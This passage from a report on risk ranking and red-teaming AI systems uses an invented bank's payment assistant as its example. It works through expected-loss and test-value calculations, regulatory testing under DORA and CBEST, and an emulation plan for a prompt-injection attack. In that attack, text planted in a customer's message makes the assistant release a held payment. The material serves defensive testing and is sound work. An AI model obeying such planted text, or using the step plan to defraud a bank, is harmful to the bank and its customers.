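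To cover the other scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts. For the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Even where the model agreed with the nine people, they could both be wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and offer them mainly so that other experts can say where they disagree.

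The methodology paper describes a check that the bank could easily copy. Before sending 12 probability estimates to a reviewer, the researchers falsified three of them and their supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. The trial involved only one reviewer, and although it showed that he was reading critically, it did not show that the other nine estimates were right. But if the bank's reviewers approved a falsified estimate, the bank would know that their approval of the rest meant little.

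### Should impact set the priority?

In its guidance of February 2026, Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood does not work for AI systems on a massive scale. Impact should determine priority, so that severe risks get attention however rare they are. Likelihood should determine only the response: people can handle rare, severe failures case by case, while frequent failures need automatic controls. The argument rests on three premises:

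1. At a large enough scale, rare events become common.
2. A low likelihood gives false comfort and creates pressure to dismiss severe risks.
3. Multiplying the two numbers therefore misleads.

Microsoft supports the first premise with the example of an event that happens once in a million interactions, which may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. This holds for a service with billions of interactions a day, but few organisations run one. If the invented bank's assistant handled 5,000 messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in 200 days.

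Scale belongs in the frequency term. A rate of one in a million describes a single interaction, so anyone calculating an annual loss has to multiply it by the number of interactions in a year. For a global service the result will be very large, and the low rate will give the team no reason to dismiss the risk. Microsoft's example shows the danger of omitting this step, but it gives little reason to abandon the calculation.

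A failure rate per interaction can mislead when attacks are deliberate, because attackers search for failures instead of encountering them at random. If one wording in a million makes the assistant release a payment, a fraudster who finds it can reuse it the same afternoon and sell it to others. The risk therefore depends on how likely somebody is to find the wording and how many times they can use it before the bank reacts. The bank's formula allows for this by counting campaigns instead of messages.

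Microsoft offers no data for the second premise, which is about how people behave. It is plausible, since a manager with a deadline has a motive to call a risk unlikely. Multiplying the labels on a matrix also undervalues rare, severe risks. The experiments by Sutherland and colleagues provide slight evidence against the premise. When participants could reduce either the likelihood or the impact of a flood by one band, they slightly preferred to reduce the impact. However, none of them had a product to launch, so the result is weak evidence about pressure inside a company.

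Ranking by impact also gives a team that wants a larger budget a reason to imagine a catastrophe, and someone can imagine one for almost any system. If frequency cannot lower a risk's priority, people can dispute its rank only by disputing the size of the harm. The experts in the cyber study disagreed more about the size of harm than about probabilities, so impact is not obviously a more reliable basis for ranking. The invented bank would also rank scenario A last, although A would cost it about €1.8 million over ten years.

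The third premise is partly mistaken, because multiplying likelihood by impact gives the correct long-run average loss if the estimates are correct. But the premise is right that two risks with the same average can need different treatment. An €8 million loss once in 50 years and a €160,000 loss every year have the same expected value, and a bank with thin reserves would be right to fear the first one more.

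Microsoft's rule also brings likelihood back at the next step, because a team that chooses between automatic controls and human reviewers according to frequency is using likelihood to allocate its budget. In practice, the two approaches differ mainly over whether a team may set aside a severe risk because it is rare. Microsoft says it may not, and that every identified threat needs an explicit plan. This is good advice even for a team that continues to multiply likelihood by impact.

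### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

The case for putting impact first is strongest when an organisation could not recover from the harm. Actual losses average out to the expected loss only over many years, and a bankrupt organisation will not last that long. If losing €8 million would close the invented bank, C's expected loss of €160,000 a year would be irrelevant. Murray and colleagues similarly concede that their own method probably underestimates risks with rare but enormous losses, and they recommend modelling those risks separately.

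*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the third paper in the December set, compares five established industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. Microsoft's advice to set "never do" boundaries for an AI system fits this pattern.

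Even the strictest of these rules may contain a probability, though. According to the methodology paper, US aviation regulators limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The severity of a crash determines the limit, but engineers still have to estimate how often such failures will occur to show that an aircraft meets it.

Expected loss is also hard to estimate when the probability of an attack is unknown. The invented bank has never seen an attack like C, and its estimate of one attempt in 20 years is close to a guess. If the true frequency were anywhere from one attempt in five years to one in 200 years, C's expected loss would be between €640,000 and €16,000. C could be the largest of the four risks or by far the smallest, and quoting €160,000 would hide this. Ranking by impact avoids guessing the frequency, but it treats one attempt in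 five years the same as one in 200 years. The bank would do better to report the range and say what evidence would narrow it, such as signs that fraud groups are recruiting bank staff.

A less expensive harm can be harder to undo. C costs €8 million, but the bank can remove the false verdicts, retrain the classifier and refund its customers. D costs the bank €3 million, but it can never make the stolen customer records secret again. Ranking scenarios by expected loss or by impact in euros can hide this difference, especially if the €3 million covers only the bank's costs and not its customers'. The bank could therefore set a rule that one stolen account must never give access to all its customer records, and treat any violation as urgent, even though D has the lowest expected loss of the four.

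## From a ranking of risks to a choice of tests

The invented bank has ranked its four scenarios by expected loss, and planted text (scenario B) comes first by a narrow margin. The ranking doesn't show where a test would help most. A test doesn't reduce a risk, so it pays for itself only if the bank then does something different, such as buying a control it would have skipped or skipping one it would have bought.

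### The value of information

The value of information is how much knowing something before making a decision lowers the decision's expected cost. Even when the risk is large, the information is worth nothing if the bank would make the same choice whatever the test found.

In scenario B, the bank expects two attempts a year, each with a 25% chance of success and a loss of €400,000 if it succeeds. The 25% is a weighted average of two possibilities. The bank's experts think there is a 7/11 probability that the assistant resists planted text well, in which case an attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and a 4/11 probability that it resists badly, in which case an attempt succeeds 60% of the time. The bank could require an analyst to approve every release, which would cost €150,000 a year and, for this calculation, remove the loss completely.

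| Choice | Yearly cost if the assistant resists well (7/11) | Yearly cost if it resists badly (4/11) | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the assistant as it is | €40,000 | €480,000 | €200,000 |
| Buy human approval | €150,000 | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Run a perfect test, then take the cheaper option | €40,000 | €150,000 | €80,000 |

Without a test, the bank should buy human approval, because €150,000 is less than €200,000. A perfect test would tell it which kind of assistant it has:

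expected cost with the test = 7/11 × €40,000 + 4/11 × €150,000 = €80,000

value of the test = €150,000 − €80,000 = €70,000 a year

The bank should therefore pay at most €70,000 for each year that the answer stays valid. If the supplier replaces the language model after six months, the answer may be worth half as much.

All of this saving comes from the possibility that the test finds the assistant strong, which would save the bank €110,000 a year. If the test finds it weak, the bank will buy human approval, as it already planned to. A red team that measures its success by the attacks that work could easily regard the more valuable result as a failure.

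The price of the control matters as much as the size of the risk. The bank would buy human approval at €30,000 a year even for a strong assistant, which loses €40,000, and would not buy it at €500,000 even for a weak one. The test would be worth nothing at either price because its result would not change the decision. It would be worth most, about €102,000, if approval cost €200,000, because without the test the bank would have no reason to prefer buying approval or going without it.

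A real test gives less information than a perfect one. Suppose the testers imitate one complete campaign. If it succeeds, the bank buys human approval as planned. If it fails, the probability that the assistant is strong rises from 64% to 81%, and the expected loss falls to about €125,000, so the bank does without human approval. Averaged over both results, this attempt is worth €18,500. Three independent attempts would be worth about €52,000, but sending the same wording three times would not make the attempts independent.

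The probabilities are guesses, but the value of a test is less sensitive to them than one might expect. A perfect test would still be worth €66,000 if the bank put the chance of a weak assistant at 20% instead of about 36%, and €55,000 if it put the chance at 50%.

A harder objection to answer is that the calculation covers only decisions the bank has foreseen. A red team that sets out to plant text may discover an unguarded interface that nobody had listed, and the €70,000 doesn't include the value of such a discovery. A test may also persuade a reluctant board to pay for a control that the security team already knows the bank needs.

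### Large risks that are poor candidates for a test

Scenario A, in which fraudsters shape payments to pass the classifier, has the second-highest expected loss, at €180,000 a year. The bank already has a good estimate of the fraudsters' 30% success rate, because they try about once a month and customers report many of the payments that get through. A test that imitated them would mostly confirm that figure, and the bank can decide whether to buy a better classifier without running one. A test would be useful if the bank were about to install a new classifier, for which it has no fraud data.

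In scenario C, the main uncertainty is how often a dishonest analyst will try to corrupt the training data. A red team can measure how often an attack succeeds, but not how often people will attempt it.

Suppose a second check on analysts' verdicts would cost €90,000 a year. If the attack is attempted once in 200 years, the bottom of the bank's range, it would cost an average of €40,000 a year even if it always succeeded, so no test result could justify the check. If it is attempted once in five years, the top of the range, any success rate above about 6% would justify the check. Better evidence about insiders would therefore help the bank more than a test.

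Tests are also less useful for making decisions when nobody can repair the weakness being tested. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have studied altered images that fool image classifiers for over a decade, with little progress on preventing them. The bank should similarly assume that some wording will fool its assistant, so it would learn little from finding one example. It would learn more by testing how often such attacks get past the controls around the assistant, because it can change those controls. Sinha and colleagues also advise red teams to estimate the value of AI assets and the likelihood of exploitation before an engagement. The bank could use those estimates to work out which test results would matter.

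### Coverage, shared defences and the cost of testing

If the bank can afford several tests, it should consider how much their results overlap. Choosing only the highest-scoring attacks could use the whole budget on variations of one weakness. For example, planted text in a message and planted text in an attachment both depend on how the assistant treats untrusted text, so the result of one test partly predicts the result of the other. Testing planted text and stolen cloud credentials (scenario D) would cover two unrelated routes of attack.

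Scenario D has the lowest expected loss of the four, at €120,000, but the defences against it protect the classifier and the analysts' verdicts as well as the customer records. Testing whether one stolen account gives access to all three would therefore provide evidence about scenarios A, C and D. The bank would have missed this if it had considered only D's own expected loss.

The bank must subtract the cost of a test from its value. That cost includes the testers' fees, the time of the bank's staff and the damage the test might do. A 1% chance of causing a €1 million outage adds €10,000 to the expected cost. The bank can test planted text cheaply with dummy payments. Putting false verdicts into the live training data would be much more dangerous, so the bank should test scenario C on a copy of the classifier. This would not show whether its staff notice the false verdicts.

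These considerations produce a different order from the ranking by loss:

| Scenario | Expected loss a year | What a test could add | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: planted text | €200,000 | Whether the bank needs human approval of releases | Test first |
| D: stolen cloud credentials | €120,000 | Whether one account opens the records, verdicts and classifier | Test second |
| C: false verdicts | €160,000 | How easily false verdicts change the classifier, but not how often insiders try | Small test on a copy |
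| A: shaped payments | €180,000 | Little beyond the existing fraud data | Wait for a new classifier |

The bank should also reserve some testing capacity for an attack that its threat intelligence doesn't support. The team should be able to name a decision that the test result would affect, as well as an open route, a capable attacker and serious harm.

Any such ranking depends on judgement. Shostack + Friends recommend checking whether different people rank the same threats alike, and whether one person ranks them consistently over time. They also warn that teams may never return to the threats they set aside. To guard against this, the bank could record why it postponed scenario A and what would lead it to reconsider, such as a rise in fraud losses.

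### A method for ranking techniques

Some of the selection can start from shared data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* ranks entries in ATT&CK, the catalogue of conventional attack techniques, by three properties:

- **Prevalence:** how often attackers use the technique.
- **Choke point:** whether many attacks have to pass through it, so that blocking it would disrupt them all.
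- **Actionability:** how far defenders can detect the technique or reduce its effect.

The method gives each technique a weighted score, and an online calculator lists the top ten for a particular organisation. Microsoft, which took part in the project, says the prevalence figures came from 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense itself calls the data "hardly perfect" and presents the list as a starting point. Prevalence is particularly hard to measure. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* combined 22 public sources of statistics and found that a third of all techniques, and 85% of the narrower sub-techniques, appeared in none of them. The counts can't show whether a missing technique is rare or is common but hard to detect.

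This problem is much worse for attacks on AI. The 57 case studies in ATLAS are far too few to estimate how common each technique is. The sightings also come from security tools that detect conventional attacks and probably wouldn't distinguish a customer's message containing a planted sentence from any other message. If the bank gave prompt injection a prevalence of zero because no tool had reported it, the bank would be treating missing data as evidence of safety.

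Choke points transfer better, because a team can find them by studying the system itself. At the invented bank, planted text has to pass through prompt assembly whether it arrives in a message, a letter or an old case note, so the team could learn about all three from a test there. Actionability transfers less well because it favours techniques with known defences. That is reasonable for a team deciding what to defend against, but a tester may learn more from a weakness whose defences are unproven.

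The ranking also doesn't reflect what an organisation has to lose. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, teams identify the components whose failure would defeat the mission before they look for techniques, and the calculator is only one source of ideas. The bank could use the calculator this way to choose the steps of scenario D, but for the other three scenarios it would have to rely mainly on its own diagrams and estimates.

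### Selecting scenarios under financial regulation

Financial regulators have formalised how scenarios are selected. The UK scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. In the EU, the ECB publishes TIBER-EU, a framework for red-team tests based on threat intelligence. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms to run such tests, which it calls threat-led penetration tests. Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) explains that these firms must run one at least every three years, and that the ECB uses TIBER-EU for the large banks it supervises. The ECB can change the required frequency of the tests (ECB, 2025).

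*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow the TIBER-EU method. They cover systemically important banks, among others, unless the authority decides that a particular bank's risk doesn't justify a test. They would apply to the invented bank only if it were large or important enough.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* describes the equivalent UK process. The two regimes divide the work differently:

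| | CBEST | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the functions to test? | The regulator names the important business services, and the firm proposes the systems behind them | The firm picks them using seven criteria; its management body and the authority approve the scope |
| Who writes the scenarios? | An outside intelligence provider writes them, and the testers turn them into a plan | An outside intelligence provider proposes them, and the testers turn those selected into a plan |
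| Who approves them? | The regulator reviews and agrees them at a workshop | The head of the firm's control team selects them, and the authority approves the intelligence report and the test plan |
| How many scenarios? | No fixed number | At least three |
| How long? | About 14 weeks for the testing phase, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks of active testing |

The seven DORA criteria are a function's importance to the financial sector, its importance to the firm's daily business, how easily another function could replace it, its links with other functions, its location, how much other firms depend on it, and any available threat intelligence. A large bank may have too many functions for one test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives a maximum of ten functions as a rule of thumb, and the testers need not attack all of them. For each system in scope, the firm sets at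 least one "flag", an objective for the testers such as altering a protected record.

A firm that chooses which of its functions to test could leave out the ones it knows are weak. DORA counters this by making the firm explain why it omits any critical function. In CBEST, the regulator makes the initial choice, and the testing companies must report any firm they suspect of manipulating the scope to exclude vulnerable systems.

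Under DORA, the intelligence provider's scenarios must use different attackers and methods, and together the scenarios must target every function in scope. The provider bases at least three scenarios on the attackers with the highest threat severity scores. One must involve the loss of a service, one the corruption of data, and one the exposure of confidential information.

The invented bank's list does not meet this requirement. Scenario D would expose customer records and scenario C would corrupt data, but none of the four is mainly about losing a service. The bank would have to add a scenario such as ransomware that stops payments. CBEST sets no such quota, but its participants must always analyse and discuss attacks by insiders and through suppliers. They may also combine steps that several scenarios share, which saves time and keeps their different endings.

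The head of the control team then weighs the provider's recommendation, the views of the authority's test managers, whether the testers can carry out each scenario, and the firm's size and risk. At most one selected scenario may lack a basis in threat intelligence. It can be "forward-looking and potentially fictive" if it anticipates how threats may develop. This gives firms across the EU the option that the older Belgian and Dutch tests called "scenario X".

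Neither set of rules requires a firm to say in advance which decision the test result could change. A firm could therefore spend months confirming a weakness it had already paid to fix. The authorities have a reason to accept some of this waste, because they want evidence about the whole sector's resilience as well as one bank's choices. The criteria are also broad enough to let a control team choose the more informative of two equally serious scenarios.

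### Whether these tests include AI

The delegated regulation and the CBEST guide don't mention AI, but they don't exclude it. A bank that puts payments in scope has to identify the computer systems that support them, which could include a fraud classifier or an assistant that releases payments. The scenarios and flags then determine whether the testers attack the model.

Published results do not show that they have done so. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which the most common attackers were capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios involved suppliers, social engineering and insiders. The weaknesses were conventional, such as poorly protected passwords, badly configured systems and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. AI appears only as part of the sector's growing exposure and as a tool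 for attackers. The report covers only the most significant findings and does not identify firms, so it could have omitted a test of an AI component.

Regulators have paid more attention to AI in 2026, but largely to other problems. The Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, have jointly warned that criminals could use the most advanced AI models to attack firms faster and more cheaply. According to *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the ECB has given large banks until 31 October 2026 to submit action plans against such attacks. A bank could strengthen all its conventional defences and still have an assistant that follows instructions planted by an attacker.

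The Bank of England is also studying the risks of financial firms' own use of AI, but across the whole market. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using scenario analysis and simulations to examine "herding", in which many traders act alike. These methods could show whether AI trading agents might destabilise a market, but not whether a fraudster can manipulate one bank's assistant.

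The invented bank therefore can't assume that a regulatory test would cover scenario B. It would have to list the assistant among the systems in scope and propose a flag, such as releasing a dummy payment that is on hold. If the intelligence provider found too little evidence of similar attacks, the bank could ask to include scenario B as the one scenario allowed without such evidence.

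## Turning a scenario into an emulated attack

The invented bank will first test scenario B, in which text planted in a customer's message makes the assistant release a held payment. That description is too vague to test. Two testers could word the message differently, choose payments of different sizes and disagree about whether the attack had worked. An emulation plan specifies these details in advance, so another team can run the same attack later and compare the results.

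### The parts of an emulation plan

Early emulation plans imitated named groups that attack conventional networks. MITRE has published the plans it uses to evaluate security vendors' products. One imitates Wizard Spider, a Russia-based criminal group that became known for the banking malware Trickbot and began using ransomware in 2018. Damodaran and Rowe (2025) use that plan in *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* to show how a team can automate an attack.

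A plan starts with a summary of the intelligence about the attacker. The bank's summary would describe a fraud group that sends small test payments, reuses wording that has worked, and used to tell customer service that an analyst had already cleared a payment. It should also include the limits of the evidence. Nobody has recorded this group attacking an AI assistant, so the planners can copy the group's habits but have to guess how it would apply them to a new target, which makes that part of the test, strictly speaking, a simulation.

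The steps follow in order, each with its expected effect and its preconditions, which must be true before the step can run. Damodaran and Rowe distinguish preconditions that depend on an earlier step, on the state of the system, and on outside circumstances such as the time of day. At the bank, these could be that the planted text has reached the assistant, the payment is still on hold, and it is the weekend, when few analysts are working. Testers should check preconditions as late as possible, because a defender may have undone an earlier step. If an analyst cancels the payment before the assistant reads the message, the attack never took place, so it doesn't count as a failed attack.

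The expected effect is the observable change that shows a step has worked. For example, "the payment system receives an instruction to release the payment" is a better expected effect than "the assistant is fooled", which nobody can observe directly.

The plan also names the tools, because changing a tool can alter what defenders see. In the original Wizard Spider plan, a human operator logs in to a central server through remote desktop. Damodaran and Rowe replaced the operator with a remote access program so that the attack could run automatically. Both versions reach the server, but a defender who looks only for remote desktop logins could catch the original and miss the automated one.

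For each step, the plan lists what the defenders should see. MITRE's evaluators write such criteria to judge whether a vendor's product detected the attack. Without them, the bank could not tell whether the absence of an alarm meant that its staff had missed the step or that the step had produced nothing to detect.

The plan ends with clean-up instructions. Damodaran and Rowe keep clean-up separate from the automated attack because people will find it easier to trust the restored system. In an AI-enabled system, clean-up has to cover more than files and accounts. The bank also has to remove any planted sentence from the case notes, where it could influence the assistant months later, and analysts' verdicts on test payments, which could enter the next monthly retraining.

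### A plan for scenario B

The bank's plan uses test accounts and dummy payments. It specifies that the planted message will claim an analyst has cleared the payment, but the bank keeps the exact wording in a restricted file so that a leaked plan would be of little use to a fraudster.

| Step | Precondition | Expected effect | What defenders should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Send a small payment that the classifier will hold | The test account is open | The payment goes on hold | A new case in the analysts' queue |
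| 2. Write to the bank as the payer, with text meant for the assistant | The payment is still on hold | The text appears in the assistant's prompt | A message marked as the customer's own words |
| 3. Wait for the assistant to act | The assistant may release this amount | The payment system receives a release instruction | A release without an analyst's verdict, and a record of the text behind it |
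| 4. Let the released payment meet the bank's later checks | Step 3 succeeded | The checks pass the payment, and the test system stops it before money moves | An alert, if any check objects |
| 5. Repeat from another account with the same claim and a larger payment | Step 4 succeeded | A second payment passes | Two releases that follow similar messages |

The fifth step comes from the group's habits. A tester who only wanted to prove the weakness could stop after the fourth step, but then the bank would not learn whether its staff connect two similar releases. The team also runs each case without the planted text. If the assistant still releases the payment, something other than that text caused the release.

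### The probability that the whole chain works

The bank counts a whole campaign as one attempt, so its estimates for the steps also describe campaigns. Delivery is certain, because any customer can write to the bank and the assistant reads every message. The bank puts the probability that the assistant complies at 0.5, and the probability that the release then passes the later checks at 0.5. If the steps are independent:

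probability of success = 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This is the 25% that the bank used to calculate scenario B's expected loss of €200,000 a year. Independence means that the later checks are equally likely to pass a payment whether or not the assistant has complied. The calculation that holds in every case uses a conditional probability:

probability of success = P(delivery) × P(assistant complies, given delivery) × P(checks pass, given that the assistant complied)

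Suppose the later checks rely on the assistant's summary of the case. Text that persuades the assistant to release a payment will probably also make the summary reassuring, so the checks will pass more of these payments than usual. If they passed 80%, the campaign would succeed 40% of the time and the expected loss would be €320,000. But if only blunt text worked on the assistant, a later check might easily spot it, and the checks would pass fewer payments than usual. If they passed 20%, the campaign would succeed 10% of the time and the expected loss would be €80,000, the lowest of the four scenarios.

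The bank's other estimates imply that its experts expect the later checks to stop fewer releases when the assistant is weak. The experts thought a campaign against a weak assistant would succeed 60% of the time, but if the checks stopped half of the releases regardless of the assistant, no campaign could succeed more than 50% of the time. The overall average of 25% can still be right, but the bank shouldn't use the same 0.5 for every kind of assistant.

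For this reason, the testers should measure the later checks on releases that the planted text has produced. Releasing dummy payments by hand and counting how many pass would save time, but those payments would arrive without the misleading summary. This shortcut is still useful for testing whether the checks work at all.

### Caldera and the AI playbooks

Software can carry out much of a plan like this. MITRE (2024) describes Caldera as an open-source tool, built on ATT&CK, that lets defenders attack and test their own networks. A central server sends instructions to agents, which here are small programs on the target computers, not language models. An adversary profile specifies which techniques Caldera uses. Apache, an open-source software foundation, now hosts a copy of the code and recommends a machine with at least 8 GB of memory and two processors, so equipment is unlikely to be an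 obstacle.

In early 2023 MITRE released two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, which added ATLAS techniques and profiles of attackers who target AI-enabled systems. They may be useful for emulating an attack that begins with a conventional intrusion and ends at a model, such as the theft of the bank's classifier in scenario D. Scenario B needs less of this tooling, because the fraudster never runs a program on the bank's computers.

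More recent work comes closer to scenario B. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense runs a project called Secure AI with its member companies. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed structured playbooks for adversary emulation among the project's aims for that year. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions, and testers can choose which language model the chatbot uses.

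Cunningham and Dotter described plans to release this code publicly and to build new plugins connecting it to Caldera. MITRE does not appear to have announced either since. In a roadmap in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) also promised simulated environments for testing attacks on AI, and support for ATLAS in Attack Flow, MITRE's software for drawing an attack as connected steps. The Center has since announced version 4 of Attack Flow. A better drawing would help the bank write its plan, but somebody would still have to write the code that sends the messages and checks the results.

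Even once released, the playbook would only be a starting point. The bank's assistant reads case notes and can release money, whereas another organisation's chatbot might only answer questions. The bank would have to add a dummy payment system and its own rules for assembling prompts, since the weakness may lie there.

### Repeating an attack with the Effects Language

Damodaran and Rowe of MITRE designed the Effects Language (EL) to make an attack repeatable. An EL plan is a diagram that a computer can execute directly. Analysts usually draw attack diagrams for other people to read, and these can be ambiguous. In one published diagram of an attack by the group Muddy Water, two branches meet at a single step, and a reader cannot tell whether the attacker must complete both branches or only one. EL requires the plan's author to specify AND or OR.

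Each step in EL waits for a watchpoint, a condition that the software checks continuously during the attack. Once the condition holds, EL runs the step's effect, a small program that might copy a file or send a message. The author can add a delay to imitate an attacker who waits for weeks, a timeout after which EL abandons the step, or an alternative to run if the step fails. In scenario B, EL could send the message, watch the payment system for a release, and submit a scanned letter if there is none within a day.

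According to Damodaran and Rowe, Caldera's own planner handles only a linear sequence of steps. That would be enough for the bank's five-step plan, but it would be awkward once the team added the letter and other routes.

EL also produces what Damodaran and Rowe call proof of attack, a record of the steps in the order they ran, with the evidence that allowed each one to go ahead. The bank could use this record to tell whether the assistant refused or the message never arrived. But the proof is reliable only if the watchpoints are well chosen. If the author set EL to look for a reply from the assistant saying it had released the payment, the record would show a success even when the assistant was wrong and the payment was still on hold.

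Damodaran and Rowe prove that an EL plan will reach its goal in finite time if it has no endless loops or timeouts, a path to the goal exists, and every watchpoint is eventually satisfied. This is a useful guarantee that the software will not get stuck through a fault in its own logic, but it is not evidence that an attack will succeed, because the last condition assumes that each step has its intended effect. Damodaran and Rowe acknowledge that a real run can stall when a defender blocks a step.

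They also compared the work needed to run the Wizard Spider plan with and without EL. Their table gives the months and the number of people for each task, from which one can calculate person-months:

| | Without EL | With EL |
|---|---|---|
| First run: total months | 17 | 15.75 |
| First run: person-months | 66 | 55.25 |
| Repeat run: total months | 7 | 2.95 |
| Repeat run: person-months | 28 | 4.95 |

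Most of the saving from EL is in carrying out the attack, which took ten people two months without it and one person about a week with it. Automating the plan initially took longer with EL. Four people needed seven months, compared with five months for three people without it. Writing the report took two months either way, so it accounts for most of the time in a repeat run with EL.

Damodaran and Rowe report that EL reduced labour by 7% in the first run and 63% in the repeat. The 7% does not follow from their table, in which person-months fall by about 16%. They seem to have calculated the 63% by adding up the people assigned to each task, which counts someone who works for a week the same as someone who works for two months. Measured in person-months, labour fell by about 82% in the repeat. These figures come from the tool's developers and cover one large plan, so they are weak evidence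 of what a bank would save on a plan with five steps.

A further limit in scenario B is that EL can repeat the procedure exactly and still get a different result. A conventional command usually does the same thing each time if the computer is in the same state, but a language model can answer the same message differently. The bank therefore has to run the attack several times to estimate a success rate.

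### What a model update does to the plan

When the supplier replaces the bank's language model, the bank can keep most of the plan. The payment still goes on hold, the message arrives, and the team checks whether the payment is released. But the message's old wording may no longer work, and the estimate of 0.5 for the assistant's compliance is out of date.

Rerunning only the old wording on the new model can understate the expected loss, because real fraudsters would notice that their message had stopped working and change it. If the assistant complies with the old wording in only 10% of campaigns and the later checks still pass half of the releases, a campaign succeeds 5% of the time. The expected loss falls to €40,000 a year, which gives the bank no reason to pay €150,000 a year for human approval. But if new wording raised compliance to 40%, campaigns would succeed 20% of the time and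 the expected loss would be €160,000 a year, more than the cost of human approval.

The bank therefore needs two versions of the test. In one, the team sends identical text to the old and new models, which shows whether the update has affected a known attack. In the other, the team may reword the text within limits taken from the adversary profile, such as a month's work and the help of public chatbots. The second version is harder to repeat exactly, but it is better evidence of what the fraud group could do.

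The team should record the model version, the assistant's instructions, its tools and the case notes it read, because a change to any of them could explain a different result. It should also test the new model before the supplier withdraws the old one, since the team may be unable to repeat the comparison afterwards. Playbooks with interchangeable models, like those from Secure AI, would suit this comparison well. An update can also change the steps in the plan. If the new model asked the customer a question before releasing a payment, the plan would need another message and another expected effect.

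### OWASP's eight phases

An emulation plan covers one attack, while a full engagement also includes the work before and after it. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides an engagement into eight phases. The security company NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described the July draft in more detail. The final version may differ from that draft, but the order of the phases is the same.

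| Phase | What it could mean for scenario B |
|---|---|
| Planning | Agree on the objective, the team and the rules of engagement |
| Reconnaissance | Work out which model the assistant uses, perhaps from the way it refuses requests |
| Attack surface mapping | Find every route by which a customer's words reach the prompt |
| Exploitation | Run the emulation plan |
| Persistence | Check whether planted text in the case notes still works in a later conversation |
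| Impact assessment | Estimate how much money the attack could release |
| Reporting | Give the success rate and the evidence in a form that others can reproduce |
| Remediation | Fix the weakness, add a rule to detect the attack, and rerun the attack after each change |

Most of the bank's plan falls in the exploitation phase. The plan ends when the payments pass the later checks and does not include a test of whether the planted text survives. The team could test this by opening a new case for the same customer a month later without planting any more text.

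None of the manual's eight phases is devoted to choosing an attacker to emulate, although a team could do this during planning. A bank that followed only those phases could run a thorough test without emulating a particular attacker. By contrast, OWASP's *AI security testing* has separate steps for identifying threats, including the people behind them, and for developing attack scenarios.

NeuralTrust says the manual's scoring methods help results to hold up across model updates. Consistent scoring allows a fair comparison between two models, but it can't make last month's success rate apply to a new model. The July draft's advice on remediation is more useful here. Under it, a team turns each successful attack into a test that runs automatically whenever developers change the system.

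### Is AI red-teaming a branch of cyber red-teaming?

The invented bank also has to decide whether its ordinary red team or a group of AI specialists should run the plan. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues, several of them from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argued that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming and that the two should merge. They note that cybersecurity teams already have methods for modelling attackers, agreeing on rules, disclosing weaknesses and sharing tools. Because these teams adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, Sinha and colleagues expect them to adapt to AI.

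Their evidence of a divide is a review of 99 AI and 69 cybersecurity papers, in which neither group reported doing the other's work. The AI papers also left out vulnerability analysis and preparation before an engagement. This split makes a merger look attractive, but the review didn't test one. A test could give the same system to a mixed team and to two separate teams, then compare what they found.

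The bank's plan supports the argument for merging, because only the third step depends directly on how a language model behaves. The others involve accounts, message handling, payment checks and logs, which a conventional red team understands better than most AI researchers. The tools are converging too. Caldera gained its AI plugins in 2023, and MITRE says the October 2026 edition of ATT&CK includes new AI-focused techniques. But MITRE still maintains ATLAS as a separate catalogue, so it evidently sees some value in specialisation.

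According to Sinha and colleagues, people who think AI is too different from other software for a merger want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities and separate reward programmes, with their own rules, for people who find them. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI vulnerabilities are not different in kind from those of other software, even if AI systems are.

That reply goes too far, and much of their own paper counts against it. They say that many AI weaknesses have no known fix, that some failures appear only in rare situations, and that it is often hard to explain why a model failed. A programmer can often repair a conventional flaw by changing a little code, but if the bank's supplier trains its model to resist one planted message, other messages may still work.

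A merged field could handle many of these differences, though. Cybersecurity also has some flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Sinha and colleagues propose treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and recording each working attack as a separate instance. The bank would then keep prompt injection listed as a weakness of its assistant even after blocking a particular wording. Sinha and colleagues also recommend longer disclosure timelines for weaknesses that are hard to fix, especially in models that anyone can download. They accept much of the case for different rules, but their proposals don't create separate institutions to apply them.

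Sinha and colleagues accept that a red team testing for harms to a user's mental health needs psychologists or other specialists, and that the testers may need protection from disturbing material. These needs are unlikely to matter much for scenario B, where the harm is a stolen payment.

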